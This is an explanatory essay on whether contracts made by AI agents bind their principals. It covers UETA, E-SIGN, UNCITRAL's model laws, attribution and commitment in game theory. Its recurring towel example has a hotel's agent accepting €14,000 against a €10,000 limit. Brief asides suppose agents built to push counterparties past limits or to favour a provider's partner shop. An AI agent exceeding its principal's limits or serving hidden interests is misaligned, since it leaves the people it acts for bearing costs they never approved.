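# Contracts made by AI agents and binding commitments between them

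## Contracts, software agents and commitments

A contract is an agreement that courts will enforce. Companies and consumers now leave some of their contracting to AI agents. An AI agent is software that pursues a goal for someone by taking actions such as ordering, paying or negotiating, without approval of each step. The person or company an agent acts for is its principal, and the other side of the deal is the counterparty. If the counterparty also uses an agent, the two programs can settle a price and a delivery date without anyone on either side watching.

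Contract law determines whether such an exchange of messages creates obligations, and who owes them. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, explains why anyone would take on an obligation that is hard to escape. The two subjects overlap more than they used to because software can now do some of a court's work, such as holding a buyer's money and releasing it on delivery.

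The word "agent" has an older meaning in law, where it refers to a person who has agreed to act for another and can bind them, as a company's purchasing manager does. Calling a program an AI agent does not make it an agent in that sense, and lawyers disagree about whether the rules for human agents should extend to software.

### What makes a contract

A contract under English or American law has four requirements, which Allen and Widdison (1996), in *Can Computers Make Contracts?*, take from a standard legal encyclopaedia. There must be at least two separate parties, they must agree, they must intend the agreement to have legal force, and each side's promise must be supported by "consideration", something of value that the other side gives or promises in return. A promise of free towels lacks consideration, but a promise to sell the same towels for one euro has it, because courts do not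 usually ask whether the price was a good one. Consideration belongs to the common law, the family of legal systems that grew out of English law. French and German law do not require it. UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on trade law, describes contracts in terms that suit both traditions, as arising from "expressions of will" that the parties communicate to each other.

Courts normally look for agreement in the form of an offer and an acceptance. An offer must be definite enough that a plain "yes" would complete the deal, and it must show that its maker intends to be bound by that "yes". An acceptance must be communicated to the person who made the offer and show assent to the same terms, so a reply that changes the price is a new offer.

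Courts usually treat shop displays, catalogues and advertisements as invitations to customers to make offers, rather than as offers, and they treat an answer to "what does this cost?" as information. So when a customer asks a price, hears it and places an order, the order is typically the offer, and the shop still has to accept it. For software, this distinction determines which message in a long automated exchange forms the contract.

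The requirement of an intention to create legal relations is rarely a problem in commercial dealings, because courts presume the intention and a party who denies it has a heavy burden of proof.

Under the objective theory of contract, courts judge a party's agreement and intention by how its words and conduct would reasonably appear to the other side, although older legal writing speaks of a "meeting of minds". A buyer who signs an order for 500 towels while thinking of 50 has generally bought 500, unless the seller knew or should have known of the mistake. Someone who signs a contract without reading it is normally bound by it. Allen and Widdison quote the legal scholar Patrick Atiyah, who says the signer is "liable because of what he does rather than what he intends". His reason is that other people will act on the signature and cannot know what the signer was thinking.

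### Whose intention?

The objective theory interprets what a party did, so it presupposes that the party did something. This raises a difficulty for software, although the theory otherwise seems well suited to it, since a message reading "accepted" looks the same whether a person or a program sent it. Allen and Widdison illustrate the difficulty with a story about a widget merchant.

A buyer who has never dealt with a merchant asks the merchant's computer for the price of some widgets. The computer checks the stock, calculates a price using a complex formula it developed itself, and sends the buyer a quote. The buyer places an order. The computer replies that the order is accepted, has the widgets shipped and debits the buyer's bank account. The merchant never learns of the sale. Is there a contract, and if so, between whom?

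Most of the elements of a contract are easy to find. The buyer's order is an offer, the computer's reply matches it, and goods and money change hands. The merchant's acceptance is harder to establish, because it has to express an intention to assent and it is unclear whose intention that is. The computer's own intention would not be enough, because only human beings and legal persons such as companies can be parties to a contract, and a computer is neither. If the intention is the merchant's, it concerns a sale the merchant knew nothing about. Or perhaps the merchant's intention is stored in the program.

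That last answer works well for simple machines. The owner of a vending machine decides in advance what to sell and at what price, and the machine carries out the decision. The law does not require the owner to be thinking about the sale when it happens. The same is true of a computer instructed to accept any bid for widgets above a fixed price. Allen and Widdison think the answer fails when a program changes its own instructions based on experience. In that case, nobody chose the formula that produced the widget price, so the formula is hard to describe as a record of what the merchant wanted.

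The puzzle arises only if each deal needs its own specific human intention. The merchant intended to sell widgets through this computer at the prices it arrived at. Allen and Widdison expected courts to accept a general intention of that kind, though they also considered treating computers as legal persons. They also point out that the buyer may not know whether a fixed formula or a self-taught one produced the quotation, and has no reason to care. It would be odd if the validity of the sale depended on that difference. And if automated deals did not bind, traders would have to approve or ratify every one of them, and would lose most of the benefit of automating.

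Legislatures have since passed statutes under which a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed its making. But these statutes do not establish who the parties to a contract are or what its terms are. UNCITRAL notes that the actions of AI systems in particular may be difficult to explain or to trace to the will of a particular party.

### From vending machines to AI agents

For a long time businesses arranged their affairs so that the question rarely arose. Ticket machines and vending machines sold fixed things at fixed prices. Electronic data interchange automated more, letting the computers of regular trading partners swap orders and invoices in a standard format, but the partners first signed an "interchange agreement" that set the legal framework for these messages. The European Commission proposed a model interchange agreement in 1994. The orders were mostly repeat orders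 for goods the partners had already specified. In effect, the automated contracts all rested on a contract between humans. Allen and Widdison expected the internet to change this, as computers began to find strangers and make one-off deals with them.

Consumer products have only recently come close. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in December the company extended them from its $100-a-month plan to subscribers who pay $20, and began to offer them in Europe. A Dot can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts and services the user connects. OpenAI measures performance on errands such as booking classes and ordering groceries. Meta's competing agent, Muse, also appeared in September. *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) reports that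 it can go through a shop's checkout and pay through Link, a service of the payments company Stripe. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026) also lists negotiation among its tasks.

Agents usually need human approval before they spend money, though. Muse presents the total and waits for approval before it pays. In November OpenAI added a payment method for its agents, and in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) it promises a security check for every purchase. According to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026), the user reviews the items, sees the total, selects a card and approves with something like a face or fingerprint scan. At launch the wallet was open only to American subscribers on the more expensive plan. Confirmation prompts and purchase limits are common across the industry, as the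 Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* describes, partly because they reduce the legal risk that a customer will undo a mistaken purchase.

A person who has reviewed the basket and pressed "approve" intends that specific purchase, so the widget puzzle barely arises for these products in their current form. That may change, as Steele writes that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. Consumers seem less keen. Sataua cites a *Vogue Business* survey in which only 31% of respondents would let an AI agent shop for them, even one that understood their taste.

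Companies have less reason to insist on approving each order, and the sums are larger. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that agents are already negotiating supplier contracts and closing deals in large numbers, and that companies are still working out how much authority to give them.

### The hotel and the towels

Suppose a hotel manager instructs the hotel's AI agent to buy new towels and spend at most €10,000. The agent finds a supplier that also uses an AI agent, and the two exchange messages about quantity, quality and delivery. The supplier's agent then offers the towels for €14,000, and the hotel's agent accepts. Nobody at either company reads the messages until the invoice arrives.

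This looks like an ordinary contract, with a definite offer, a matching acceptance, an exchange of towels for money, and a commercial setting. But it is a harder case than the widgets because no human on either side knew about the sale, while Allen and Widdison's buyer was a human who did. The widget merchant also had no particular view about the price, so one can suppose that the merchant would have been content with it. The hotel's manager had stated a view in advance, and the deal contradicts it.

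The objective theory focuses on what the supplier could reasonably have understood rather than on the manager's instruction. If the €10,000 limit existed only in the hotel's own system, then from the outside the hotel simply accepted a price. The supplier's case would be weaker if the hotel's agent had mentioned the limit earlier in the negotiation, or if €14,000 was several times the going rate. Even then, it is not obvious how to determine what the supplier "understood", because only its software received the messages and its staff saw none of them.

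Who bears the extra €4,000 may also depend on what caused the overspend. The manager could have typed the limit carelessly, or the supplier could have designed its agent to push other programs past their limits. The fault could also lie with the provider, the company that built or runs the hotel's AI agent. The provider was not a party to the sale.

### Three senses of "binding"

If the hotel refuses to pay, whether the towel deal binds it depends on what "binding" means. People who write about contracts and software use the word in three ways.

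When a lawyer calls a deal binding, they mean that a court would order the hotel to pay the price or compensate the supplier. Enforcing the deal takes time and money, and it requires a court with power over the hotel.

An engineer may mean that software enforces the deal. Suppose the hotel's agent has placed €14,000 in a locked account, and a program releases the money as soon as the carrier confirms delivery. The supplier then gets paid whether or not a judge would find a valid contract, and a hotel that objects has to sue to get its money back. Software can also block the payment, for example if the payment system rejects every transfer above €10,000, but that would not settle whether the hotel legally owes the money.

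Game theorists ask whether a commitment is credible to the other players. A promise or threat is credible if others have reason to believe it because whoever made it cannot break it or would lose too much by doing so. Courts, software and reputation can each provide credibility. A supplier that depends on repeat orders, for example, may be believed without courts or software. A valid contract with a company close to bankruptcy, however, is not worth much. A commitment can also be credible when no court would enforce it. If the hotel had shown the supplier that its system could not pay more than €10,000, the supplier's agent would have had to choose between that price and no sale. Because the hotel kept the limit private, the limit did not help it bargain.

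### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard game for modeling why commitment is valuable. In a towel version, the supplier can send good towels (cooperate) or shoddy ones (defect), and the hotel can pay in full (cooperate) or find a pretext to underpay (defect). Each must choose before learning what the other has done. The payoffs below measure how much each side values the result, with the supplier's listed first.

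| | Hotel cooperates | Hotel defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplier cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Supplier defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the hotel cooperates, the supplier gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the hotel defects, the supplier gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. The supplier therefore does better by defecting whatever the hotel does, and the same reasoning applies to the hotel. Both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

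Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Such an outcome is stable, but it can be bad for every player. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could gain 2 by switching to defection. If only one player defects, the other could gain 1 by defecting too. Under mutual defection, a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0.

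Promising beforehand to cooperate does not help by itself, because it leaves the payoffs, and so the reason to defect, unchanged. A commitment has to change the payoffs or remove the option to defect. Suppose that anyone who defects loses *p* points for certain. Defecting against a cooperating partner then brings 5 − *p*, which is worse than the 3 from cooperating if *p* is more than 2. Defecting against a defecting partner brings 1 − *p*, which is worse than the 0 from cooperating if *p* is more than 1. Any penalty above 2 therefore makes cooperation the better choice in both cases, and mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium.

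With a weaker penalty of *p* = 1.5, defecting is still the better response to a cooperator (3.5 against 3), but cooperating is now the better response to a defector (0 against −0.5). If neither side randomizes, the only stable outcomes are those in which one side defects and the other cooperates.

The penalty also has to be likely to be enforced. If a cheated party can enforce it only half the time, and the players care about average results, the penalty must exceed 4 to have the same effect. A smaller penalty could be enough with automatic enforcement, if the software can tell a good towel from a shoddy one.

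## Statutes that recognise contracts made without human review

A court can supply the penalty that keeps a buyer to its word only if it finds a contract to enforce. The hotel in the towel example might argue that there is no contract, because no human at either company knew of the deal and so nobody agreed to anything. Legislatures have been answering this argument since the 1990s with rules that recognise such contracts, mostly in American statutes and in a series of texts that UNCITRAL drafted for countries to adopt.

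### The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act

American contract law is mostly state law, so lawyers who want the same rule across the country draft a "uniform act" and ask every state to pass it. The main uniform act covering contracts made without human review is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999), from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. According to the law firm Proskauer, 49 states and the District of Columbia have adopted it, with minor variations. New York has not adopted it.

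UETA's drafters were mainly worried about the many older laws that required a written document or a signature. They cite a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston that found more than 2,500 state laws requiring people to keep their cancelled checks. UETA lets electronic records replace paper ones and otherwise leaves the law unchanged. The drafters stress in a prefatory note that it is "NOT a general contracting statute".

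Under Section 7, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because it is in electronic form or because the parties used an electronic record to make it. In the drafters' example, A emails B an offer to buy widgets for delivery next Tuesday, and B accepts by email. The emails count as writing, but the contract is unenforceable because neither message states a quantity and American sales law requires one. If A had offered to buy 100 widgets for $1,000, the emails would have been enough.

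To cover contracts made without human review, the drafters defined an "automated transaction" as one in which no individual reviews, in the ordinary course, what one or both parties do or send. One of their examples is a carmaker whose computer orders parts from a supplier's computer. If an employee of the supplier reads and accepts each order, only the carmaker's side is automated, but the sale still falls within the definition. An order that an online bookshop's system confirms without staff also falls within it. Many purchases through today's shopping agents therefore qualify even if the user approves the basket, because no human at the shop looks at the order.

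Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a program is an "electronic agent" if someone uses it "independently to initiate an action or respond to electronic records" without an individual's review. A ten-line script can qualify, since the definition does not depend on how sophisticated the program is. The law firm Proskauer thinks AI agents "arguably qualify" too, and the Future of Privacy Forum treats UETA as the existing law for mistaken purchases by such agents.

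Proskauer's "arguably" is understandable, because the drafters assumed that an electronic agent could act only within its preset programming. But in a comment on the definition, they quote Allen and Widdison on computers that learn from experience and modify their own instructions, and suggest that agents might act "autonomously, and not just automatically" within the useful life of the statute. Courts could then interpret the definition to cover these new abilities. This history would make it hard to argue that AI agents are too advanced for UETA.

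UETA applies only if each party has agreed to deal electronically. Under section 5, this agreement need not be a formal contract, and a court can infer it from conduct. Someone who hands out a business card with an email address has probably agreed to receive emails about that business, and someone who orders books online has agreed to an electronic sale of those books. A carmaker could not use UETA to make a recall notice on its website count as notice to an owner who never visited the site. The drafters also doubt that a clause in the fine print of a paper form would be enough to show agreement by a buyer who has never dealt with the seller electronically. A party who agrees to one electronic transaction can still refuse others, and cannot waive that right by contract.

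Section 5 concerns the medium, not who or what is using it. If a saleswoman negotiates by email with an AI agent that she believes is a human buyer, she has still agreed to deal by email, which seems to be all the section requires.

### The rule for two electronic agents

Section 14(1) is the most important rule for the towel deal. It allows the parties' electronic agents to form a contract by interacting with each other, "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the programs did or the terms they reached. The rest of section 14 covers humans who deal with a program, and leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary law. State legislatures could adopt the wording unchanged, and the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* repeats the rule word for word.

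An acceptance normally has to reach the person who made the offer, which is a problem if that person isn't available to read it. Under section 15 of UETA, a message is received when it enters a system that the recipient uses for such messages, in a form the system can process, even if no individual knows about it.

Section 14(1) does not mention intention, which was the difficulty in the story of the widget merchant. In their official comment, the drafters write that the section defeats any claim that a contract fails for lack of human intent when it was formed, because the necessary intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine". This is close to the general intention that Allen and Widdison expected courts to accept. The comments are not part of the statute, but courts use them as a guide to its meaning.

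Proskauer sees a problem with the phrase "programing and use", which seems to imply that the same intention lies behind both. With AI agents, the provider does most of the programming and a customer uses the agent, and they may want different things. A provider could, for example, design its agent to favour a shop it has a commercial partnership with, even when that shop's goods are poor value for the user. Proskauer doubts that a small conflict of this kind would let a user escape responsibility for a purchase, but expects larger ones to raise harder questions.

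This is a good criticism of the comment but a weaker one of the rule. A user who sends an agent shopping intends to buy things through it, whatever preferences the provider has built in, and section 14(1) does not require an intention to buy the particular item. The provider's hidden preference seems more relevant to who should pay for a bad purchase than to whether a purchase took place.

Proskauer also points out that the drafters called an electronic agent a tool with "no independent volition of its own", and that an AI agent might one day have intentions that are neither the provider's nor the user's. The comment's account of intention would then need replacing, but section 14(1) could still apply because it depends on the absence of human review, not on the program's internal workings.

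### E-SIGN and New York

Congress passed the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act, or E-SIGN, in 2000 to cover interstate and foreign commerce. Under E-SIGN, a court may not reject a contract solely because electronic agents took part in making it, as long as the agents' actions are "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The act defines an electronic agent almost as UETA does, but specifies that there must be no human review "at the time of the action or response", so a program still counts as an electronic agent if a manager reads its log the next morning.

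The attribution condition considerably limits the protection. A supplier who relies on E-SIGN has to show that the software's act counts as the hotel's act, and E-SIGN provides no test for this. UETA has a less explicit version of the condition in section 14(1), which refers to the electronic agents "of the parties". The difference matters little for most American deals, because E-SIGN generally lets a state that has adopted UETA apply UETA instead.

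New York has its own Electronic Signatures and Records Act, which gives electronic records the same force as other records but contains no rule on electronic agents. Proskauer suggests that a New York court could fill the gap with E-SIGN's rule, or look to UETA and its comments for guidance. A state appellate court has described E-SIGN's equal treatment of electronic and paper contracts as part of New York law, even for deals with no interstate element. However, the court was discussing electronic documents and signatures, not contracts that no human had read. The legal status of a purely local deal between two AI agents is therefore slightly less certain in New York than in New Jersey.

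The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA) set out its own electronic contracting rules for software licences and similar deals, but only Maryland and Virginia enacted it.

### From electronic messages to automated systems

UNCITRAL's recognition rule developed in three stages. The first was the 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce, a template that countries can copy into their own legislation, as American states do with a uniform act. Article 11 protects contracts made with "data messages", meaning information generated, sent, received or stored electronically. Like UETA's section 7, it addresses the medium used to make a contract. UNCITRAL's guide to the law recognised that computers might form contracts, but the article has no special rule for contracts that nobody reviews. UETA's drafters name article 11 as the source of their section 14, which goes well beyond it.

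UNCITRAL followed in 2005 with the Electronic Communications Convention, a treaty that binds the countries that join it. Article 12 protects contracts formed by an "automated message system", whether the system deals with a human or with another such system. The definition of that term shares some wording with UETA's definition of an electronic agent. The convention covers only contracts between parties in different countries. UNCITRAL (2025) writes in the guide to its newest model law that the earlier work focused on computers exchanging orders through electronic data interchange and people ordering through websites.

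The newest text, the 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, began with a Czech proposal in 2018 to monitor legal developments around AI and "smart contracts", programs that can carry out some or all of a contract automatically. In 2022 UNCITRAL asked a working group to collect and revise its existing rules before looking for new ones. The group wrote a set of principles, and in October 2023 it asked the secretariat to turn them into legislation. UNCITRAL adopted the result by consensus in July 2024. That December, the UN General Assembly recommended it to all states in a resolution adopted without a vote, *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024).

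During this work, the drafters noted that businesses were using automated contracting mainly for routine, low-risk deals, or on platforms whose rules both sides had accepted. They expected AI to handle more complicated terms and to make deals between parties with no earlier agreement. Allen and Widdison had predicted this change in 1996.

Article 1 of the 2024 law defines an "automated system" as a computer system that can act without the "necessary" review or intervention of a human. The drafters included the word "necessary" so that human supervision alone would not exclude an AI agent from the definition. Article 2 applies the law to every stage of a contract, from negotiation to performance, changes and termination. The law does not exclude consumer sales, but consumer protection law, financial regulation and other rules on the use of automated systems take precedence over it.

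An automated system may also be "deterministic or non-deterministic". A deterministic system always produces the same output from the same input, as does a script that orders 500 towels whenever the hotel's stock falls below 200. A non-deterministic system, such as an AI agent that negotiates in ordinary language, may offer €9,000 in one run and €9,300 in another after identical messages from the supplier. UNCITRAL describes the output of such a system as unpredictable in the particular case but within a range of probabilities. The recognition rules apply equally to both kinds of system, a result that Allen and Widdison thought sensible.

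The drafters left out "autonomous" and wrote of "actions" by automated systems instead of "decisions" to avoid implying that software has a will. They also avoided "artificial intelligence", partly because they wanted the law to cover simpler programs and future technologies.

Under Article 5, the recognition rule, a court may not treat a contract as invalid or unenforceable "on the sole ground that no natural person reviewed or intervened" during its formation. A separate paragraph protects each individual action, such as an offer, an acceptance or an insurer's automated rejection of a claim. Another paragraph protects contracts that an automated system performs. Some participants thought this would be useful for smart contracts, but others feared it would suggest that automated performance had previously been invalid, so the drafters let countries leave it out.

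### Terms in code and changing data

Article 6 of the 2024 law covers two features that are common in automated deals but can also occur in others.

Some contracts have terms written in computer code. Legal scholars have asked whether the law can recognise an agreement that most people cannot read without special expertise. Under article 6, being written in code is not by itself a reason to reject a contract. Judges must still work out what the terms mean, using the ordinary rules on evidence and interpretation. In many cases they will not have to interpret the code. If a hotel and a supplier agree in plain English that payment follows delivery, and a program then releases the money, the English text contains the terms and the program performs them.

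The other feature is changing information, such as a market price or a lorry's location. It can form part of the contract, as when the towel price follows a daily cotton index. It can also trigger an action without becoming a term, as when an agent places an order because the index has dropped. Article 6 protects both arrangements, but a court could still find the price too uncertain, for example if the parties chose an index that nobody publishes any more and named no replacement.

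### "On the sole ground"

These rules stop a court from rejecting a contract solely because no human reviewed it, but they leave every other reason for rejection in place. A deal between two AI agents can still fail because it is illegal, because its terms are too vague, or because a statute forbids automation for that kind of transaction. The parties can also make human review a condition themselves. If the hotel and the supplier had signed a framework agreement under which a human must approve every order, a court could reject an unapproved order without breaching article 5.

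The word "solely" limits UETA's section 7 in the same way, as the widget emails without a quantity illustrate. Section 14(1) is worded more positively, since a contract "may be formed" by electronic agents, but "may" does not make every exchange between two programs a contract. The exchange must still include an offer, an acceptance and, in common-law countries, consideration.

UNCITRAL wrote its rule this way to avoid having one contract law for humans and another for machines. This leaves some uncertainty about intention, because a party could accept that the lack of human review is no excuse but argue that nobody intended the deal. In the United States, the official comment on section 14 directly answers this argument. UNCITRAL's working group considered a similar provision, under which a person's state of mind could be inferred from how the system was designed and the circumstances in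 which the person put it to use. The group left the matter to judges instead, because the requirements of national laws vary so much.

A judge applying the 2024 law should probably be sceptical of the simple argument that a contract fails because nobody specifically intended it. Nobody has a specific intention about a contract that nobody has seen, so if the argument succeeded, article 5 would protect almost nothing. The argument that the system did something its user could not have expected is different, and falls under the law of mistake and related rules.

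### Who has adopted these rules

The 1996 Model Law is the most widely enacted. More than 90 states had enacted it by mid-2024, and *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, an article in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, puts the current figure at over 100 jurisdictions. They include every Canadian province, although Canada has not enacted any of the later UNCITRAL model laws.

The 2005 convention was in force in only 18 states when UNCITRAL adopted the 2024 law, though more than 30 had put the convention's main provisions into their own legislation. A September status table from UNCITRAL (2026) shows about 20 parties, including Singapore and Russia. China has signed but not ratified the convention, and the United States and the United Kingdom have not signed it.

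No state appears to have enacted the 2024 Model Law. The September table has no column for it, which is weak evidence by itself, but UNCITRAL's (2026) summary of enactments in 2025 also omits it, listing only laws on electronic commerce, electronic transferable records and cross-border insolvency. Such texts often spread slowly, and countries may adopt this one as part of a larger package. Slaw reports that in September 2025 the Commonwealth approved a model law on digital trade meant to help its members adopt the newer UNCITRAL texts, including the one on automated contracting.

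In a May 2026 note, the UNCITRAL secretariat (2026) drafted a single text that combines UNCITRAL's electronic commerce instruments and merges the recognition rules of 2005 and 2024 into one. At its session that summer, UNCITRAL decided on future work in both the consolidation and automated contracting.

The Americans seem content with their existing law. The *Study Committees* page of the Uniform Law Commission, which drafted UETA under an earlier name, lists groups on cash payments, subscription services for cars and the use of AI by state governments, but none on UETA. The new drafting committees in its *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026) are about deed fraud and pet ownership after divorce. A revision could still begin later, and courts can meanwhile apply UETA's 1999 definitions to AI agents.

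### The towel deal under both regimes

Suppose Massachusetts law governs the towel sale. The hotel and the supplier are both "persons" under UETA, a term that includes companies, and they are doing business with each other. UETA covers sales of goods. Both companies used software to exchange commercial messages, which is good evidence that they agreed to deal electronically. Nobody on either side reviewed the messages, so this is an automated transaction, and the two AI agents fit the definition of electronic agents. The acceptance took effect when it reached the supplier's system. Under section 14(1), the hotel cannot avoid the contract by proving that its staff knew nothing about the €14,000.

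It is less clear whether the hotel signed the acceptance. American sales law generally requires a signed record for goods worth $500 or more, and UETA defines an electronic signature as something that a *person* adopts with the intent to sign. The hotel's agent is not a person, and the manager never saw the acceptance. The supplier would reply that the hotel adopted its agent's way of confirming orders when it started using the agent, just as, under the official comment, the intention to contract comes from the use of the machine. That reply would probably succeed. The signature requirement does not apply to goods that the buyer has received and accepted, so the hotel could raise this objection mainly if it cancelled before delivery.

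The result depends on which UNCITRAL text applies. In a country that has enacted only the 1996 Model Law, the supplier can defeat an objection to the deal's electronic form, but has to rely on general contract law to answer the objection that no human took part. If the 2005 convention governs the sale, the supplier can use article 12 to answer that objection, provided the two companies are in different countries. In a country that has enacted the 2024 law, article 5 could apply to domestic and international sales. It would protect both the contract and the acceptance that completed it, even though the hotel's agent might have refused the same offer on another run.

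So the hotel is unlikely to succeed by arguing that nobody read the messages. Its better argument is that the agent exceeded the manager's €10,000 limit. The recognition rules do not settle that dispute, and E-SIGN would not protect the contract until the supplier had shown that the agent's acceptance was legally attributable to the hotel.

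## Deciding whose act the software's act is

The towel supplier received a message from a computer. The hotel owes €14,000 only if the law treats that message as the hotel's own act, a step lawyers call attribution. E-SIGN provides no test for attribution, so a court has to find one elsewhere.

Attribution is a separate question from two others that come up in the same disputes. Authentication means finding out whether an acceptance sent in the hotel's name really came from the hotel's AI agent or from someone else, such as a stranger with a stolen password. If it came from the agent, attribution links it to a person, who could be the hotel or the provider that runs the agent. The court can then turn to the legal consequences, such as whether the hotel must pay or can undo the deal because of a mistake.

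### Section 9 of UETA

Under section 9(a) of UETA, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person "if it was ...". This rule is somewhat circular. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws left existing law to determine whose act a message is, and wrote section 9 to ensure that courts apply that law to electronic messages too.

The drafters' official comment gives three examples. Someone types their name on an emailed purchase order. An authorized employee types the employer's name on one. A company's computer, programmed to order goods when inventory figures meet set conditions, issues an order with the company's name on it. The comment attributes all three orders to the person named, because a person's acts include those of their human and electronic agents.

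A supplier can prove the link with any kind of evidence. The drafters mention the line a fax machine prints across the top of a page, personal identification numbers, cryptographic keys and the parties' past dealings. They single out "security procedures", methods of verifying who sent a message, because a supplier may need one to answer a buyer who blames a hacker. A weak procedure still counts as evidence but is less persuasive. The buyer can reply with evidence of forgery.

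According to the comment, section 9 prevents courts from ascribing a message to a machine "as opposed to the person operating or programing the machine". In the example of the ordering computer, one company both operates and programs the machine. But if the hotel subscribes to an AI agent that runs on a provider's servers, the provider does most of the programming, and "operating" could describe what either company does. Other passages favour the supplier's case against the hotel. The drafters write in their prefatory note that the actions of these machines bind "the user of the machine", and in the comment on electronic agents they make whoever employs such a tool responsible for its results. Those passages are the best guide to what the drafters would have thought of a hosted agent.

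Attribution does not decide the case. Section 9(b) leaves the effect of an attributed message to its context, the parties' agreement and other law.

### From article 13 to article 7

Article 13 of UNCITRAL's 1996 Model Law covers both attribution and authentication. It attributes a message to its apparent sender, the "originator", if the originator sent it, if a person with authority sent it, or if it came from an information system "programmed by, or on behalf of, the originator to operate automatically". The hotel's own reordering script clearly meets the last condition. A hosted AI agent fits less well, because the provider built it for all its customers before the hotel signed up. The supplier would have to argue that the hotel programmed the agent by giving it a task and a spending limit, or that the provider runs it on the hotel's behalf.

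Article 13 can also treat a message as the hotel's when the hotel never authorised it. Suppose the hotel and the supplier have agreed on a procedure for checking orders. If the supplier properly follows it, the supplier may treat an order as the hotel's even if an impostor sent it. The supplier may also do so if the impostor got the hotel's password through a relationship with the hotel, as a dismissed night manager might, unless the supplier should have known that the order was not the hotel's. The supplier loses this protection once the hotel has warned it and it has had a reasonable time to react. UNCITRAL acknowledges that these rules go some way beyond attribution, because in practice they divide the risk of bad messages between the parties.

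Article 7 of the 2024 Model Law sets a narrower rule, which attributes the output of an automated system to a person instead of to the system itself. It does not cover authentication, and it leaves the consequences of attribution to other law.

A court applying article 7 would begin with any procedure the parties had agreed on. The hotel and the supplier might have signed a framework agreement that treats every order carrying a particular digital key as the hotel's. The procedure could also come from the rules of an online marketplace that both companies had joined. UNCITRAL explains that the rule covers even offers and acceptances sent before the contract in dispute exists.

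If there is no agreed procedure, article 7 attributes the action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", meaning to carry out the action, which here is accepting the supplier's offer. Under UNCITRAL's guide, judges should decide objectively, in light of all the circumstances, who has the strongest link to the action. That person need not have known about the individual steps the system took, and the court does not have to establish what the person was thinking.

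The hotel also cannot avoid attribution solely because the result surprised it. If surprise were enough, businesses would disown automated deals that turned out badly, and nobody could rely on a message from a non-deterministic system. The hotel can still raise its surprise under the law of mistake or the model law's separate rule on unexpected actions.

### When a provider runs the system

A company that writes its own ordering program chooses the rules, runs the program on its own computers and receives the goods, so it is the only party to which the program's acts could be attributed. UNCITRAL notes that it assumed arrangements like this in its earlier texts, where a party programs or operates the system or has someone do so on its behalf. It assumed in the 2024 law that parties also use systems that other companies design and run, and over which the parties have little control.

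UNCITRAL's guide suggests five factors for identifying the user. They apply to the towel deal as follows, if the hotel used a hosted agent.

| Factor | The hotel's hosted agent |
|---|---|
| Who deployed the system | The hotel set the agent to work on this purchase, though the provider keeps it running |
| Who controlled the system's operating parameters and the action | The hotel chose the task and the €10,000 limit, while the provider chose the AI model and its safeguards |
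| Who benefits from the action | The hotel gets the towels, and the provider gets a subscription fee |
| The nature and purpose of the contract | Hotels buy towels in bulk, and software companies rarely do |
| Trade usage and the parties' established practices | Earlier orders that the hotel paid for would point to the hotel |

Control is the only factor that gives the hotel much of an argument. The manager did not choose how the agent negotiates and could not have inspected the model. An update from the provider might also change the agent's behaviour overnight. If a court gave this factor enough weight, it would attribute the acceptance to the provider.

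That result would be hard to defend, because the provider would become the buyer of towels it had no use for and the hotel would have no right to demand delivery. Attribution also has to work for good deals. If the agent had found the towels for €6,000 and the supplier had tried to back out, the hotel would have insisted that the acceptance was its own. A rule that made the hotel the buyer at €6,000 and the provider the buyer at €14,000 would make attribution depend on the price. It makes more sense to attribute both purchases to the hotel and deal with the provider's mistakes in a separate claim. UNCITRAL's 2024 law permits this, because it does not affect claims that a user may have against a provider over the design or operation of a system.

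The answer can change if the provider buys in its own name. Amazon (2025) complained about such an arrangement in a letter to Perplexity, a company that makes an AI search engine and a browser. According to the letter, a Perplexity feature called "Buy with Pro" placed customers' orders in 2024 through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon objected that customers might have trouble returning products. Amazon's records would have shown Perplexity as the account holder, and Perplexity had also deployed and controlled the system, but the goods went to the customers.

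Article 7 may well attribute such an order to Perplexity. But UNCITRAL points out that a person can use an automated system on behalf of someone else and that article 7 does not displace the law of agency. A court could therefore find that Perplexity placed the order and then ask whether it did so as its customer's legal agent. The court would not need this second step if an AI agent logged in to the hotel's own account with the supplier.

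### How courts have treated machine output

Courts were holding businesses to the output of their computers well before any of these texts existed. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), an early American example, a driver's car insurance had lapsed because he had not paid the premium. He paid only after he hit a pedestrian, and State Farm's computer then issued a notice reinstating the policy from a date before the accident. State Farm blamed the computer, but the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit held the company to the notice. The court reasoned that a computer works only with the information and directions that people give it, so its errors are human errors.

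That reasoning suited a computer of the early 1970s but is less convincing for an AI agent whose exact words nobody specified. The result does not depend on it, because State Farm had also chosen to let a computer send notices to its customers, and a company that deploys an AI agent makes the same kind of choice. The court had no reason to consider an outside provider, since the case was about State Farm's own computer and whether the insurer had given up its right to treat a policy as lapsed.

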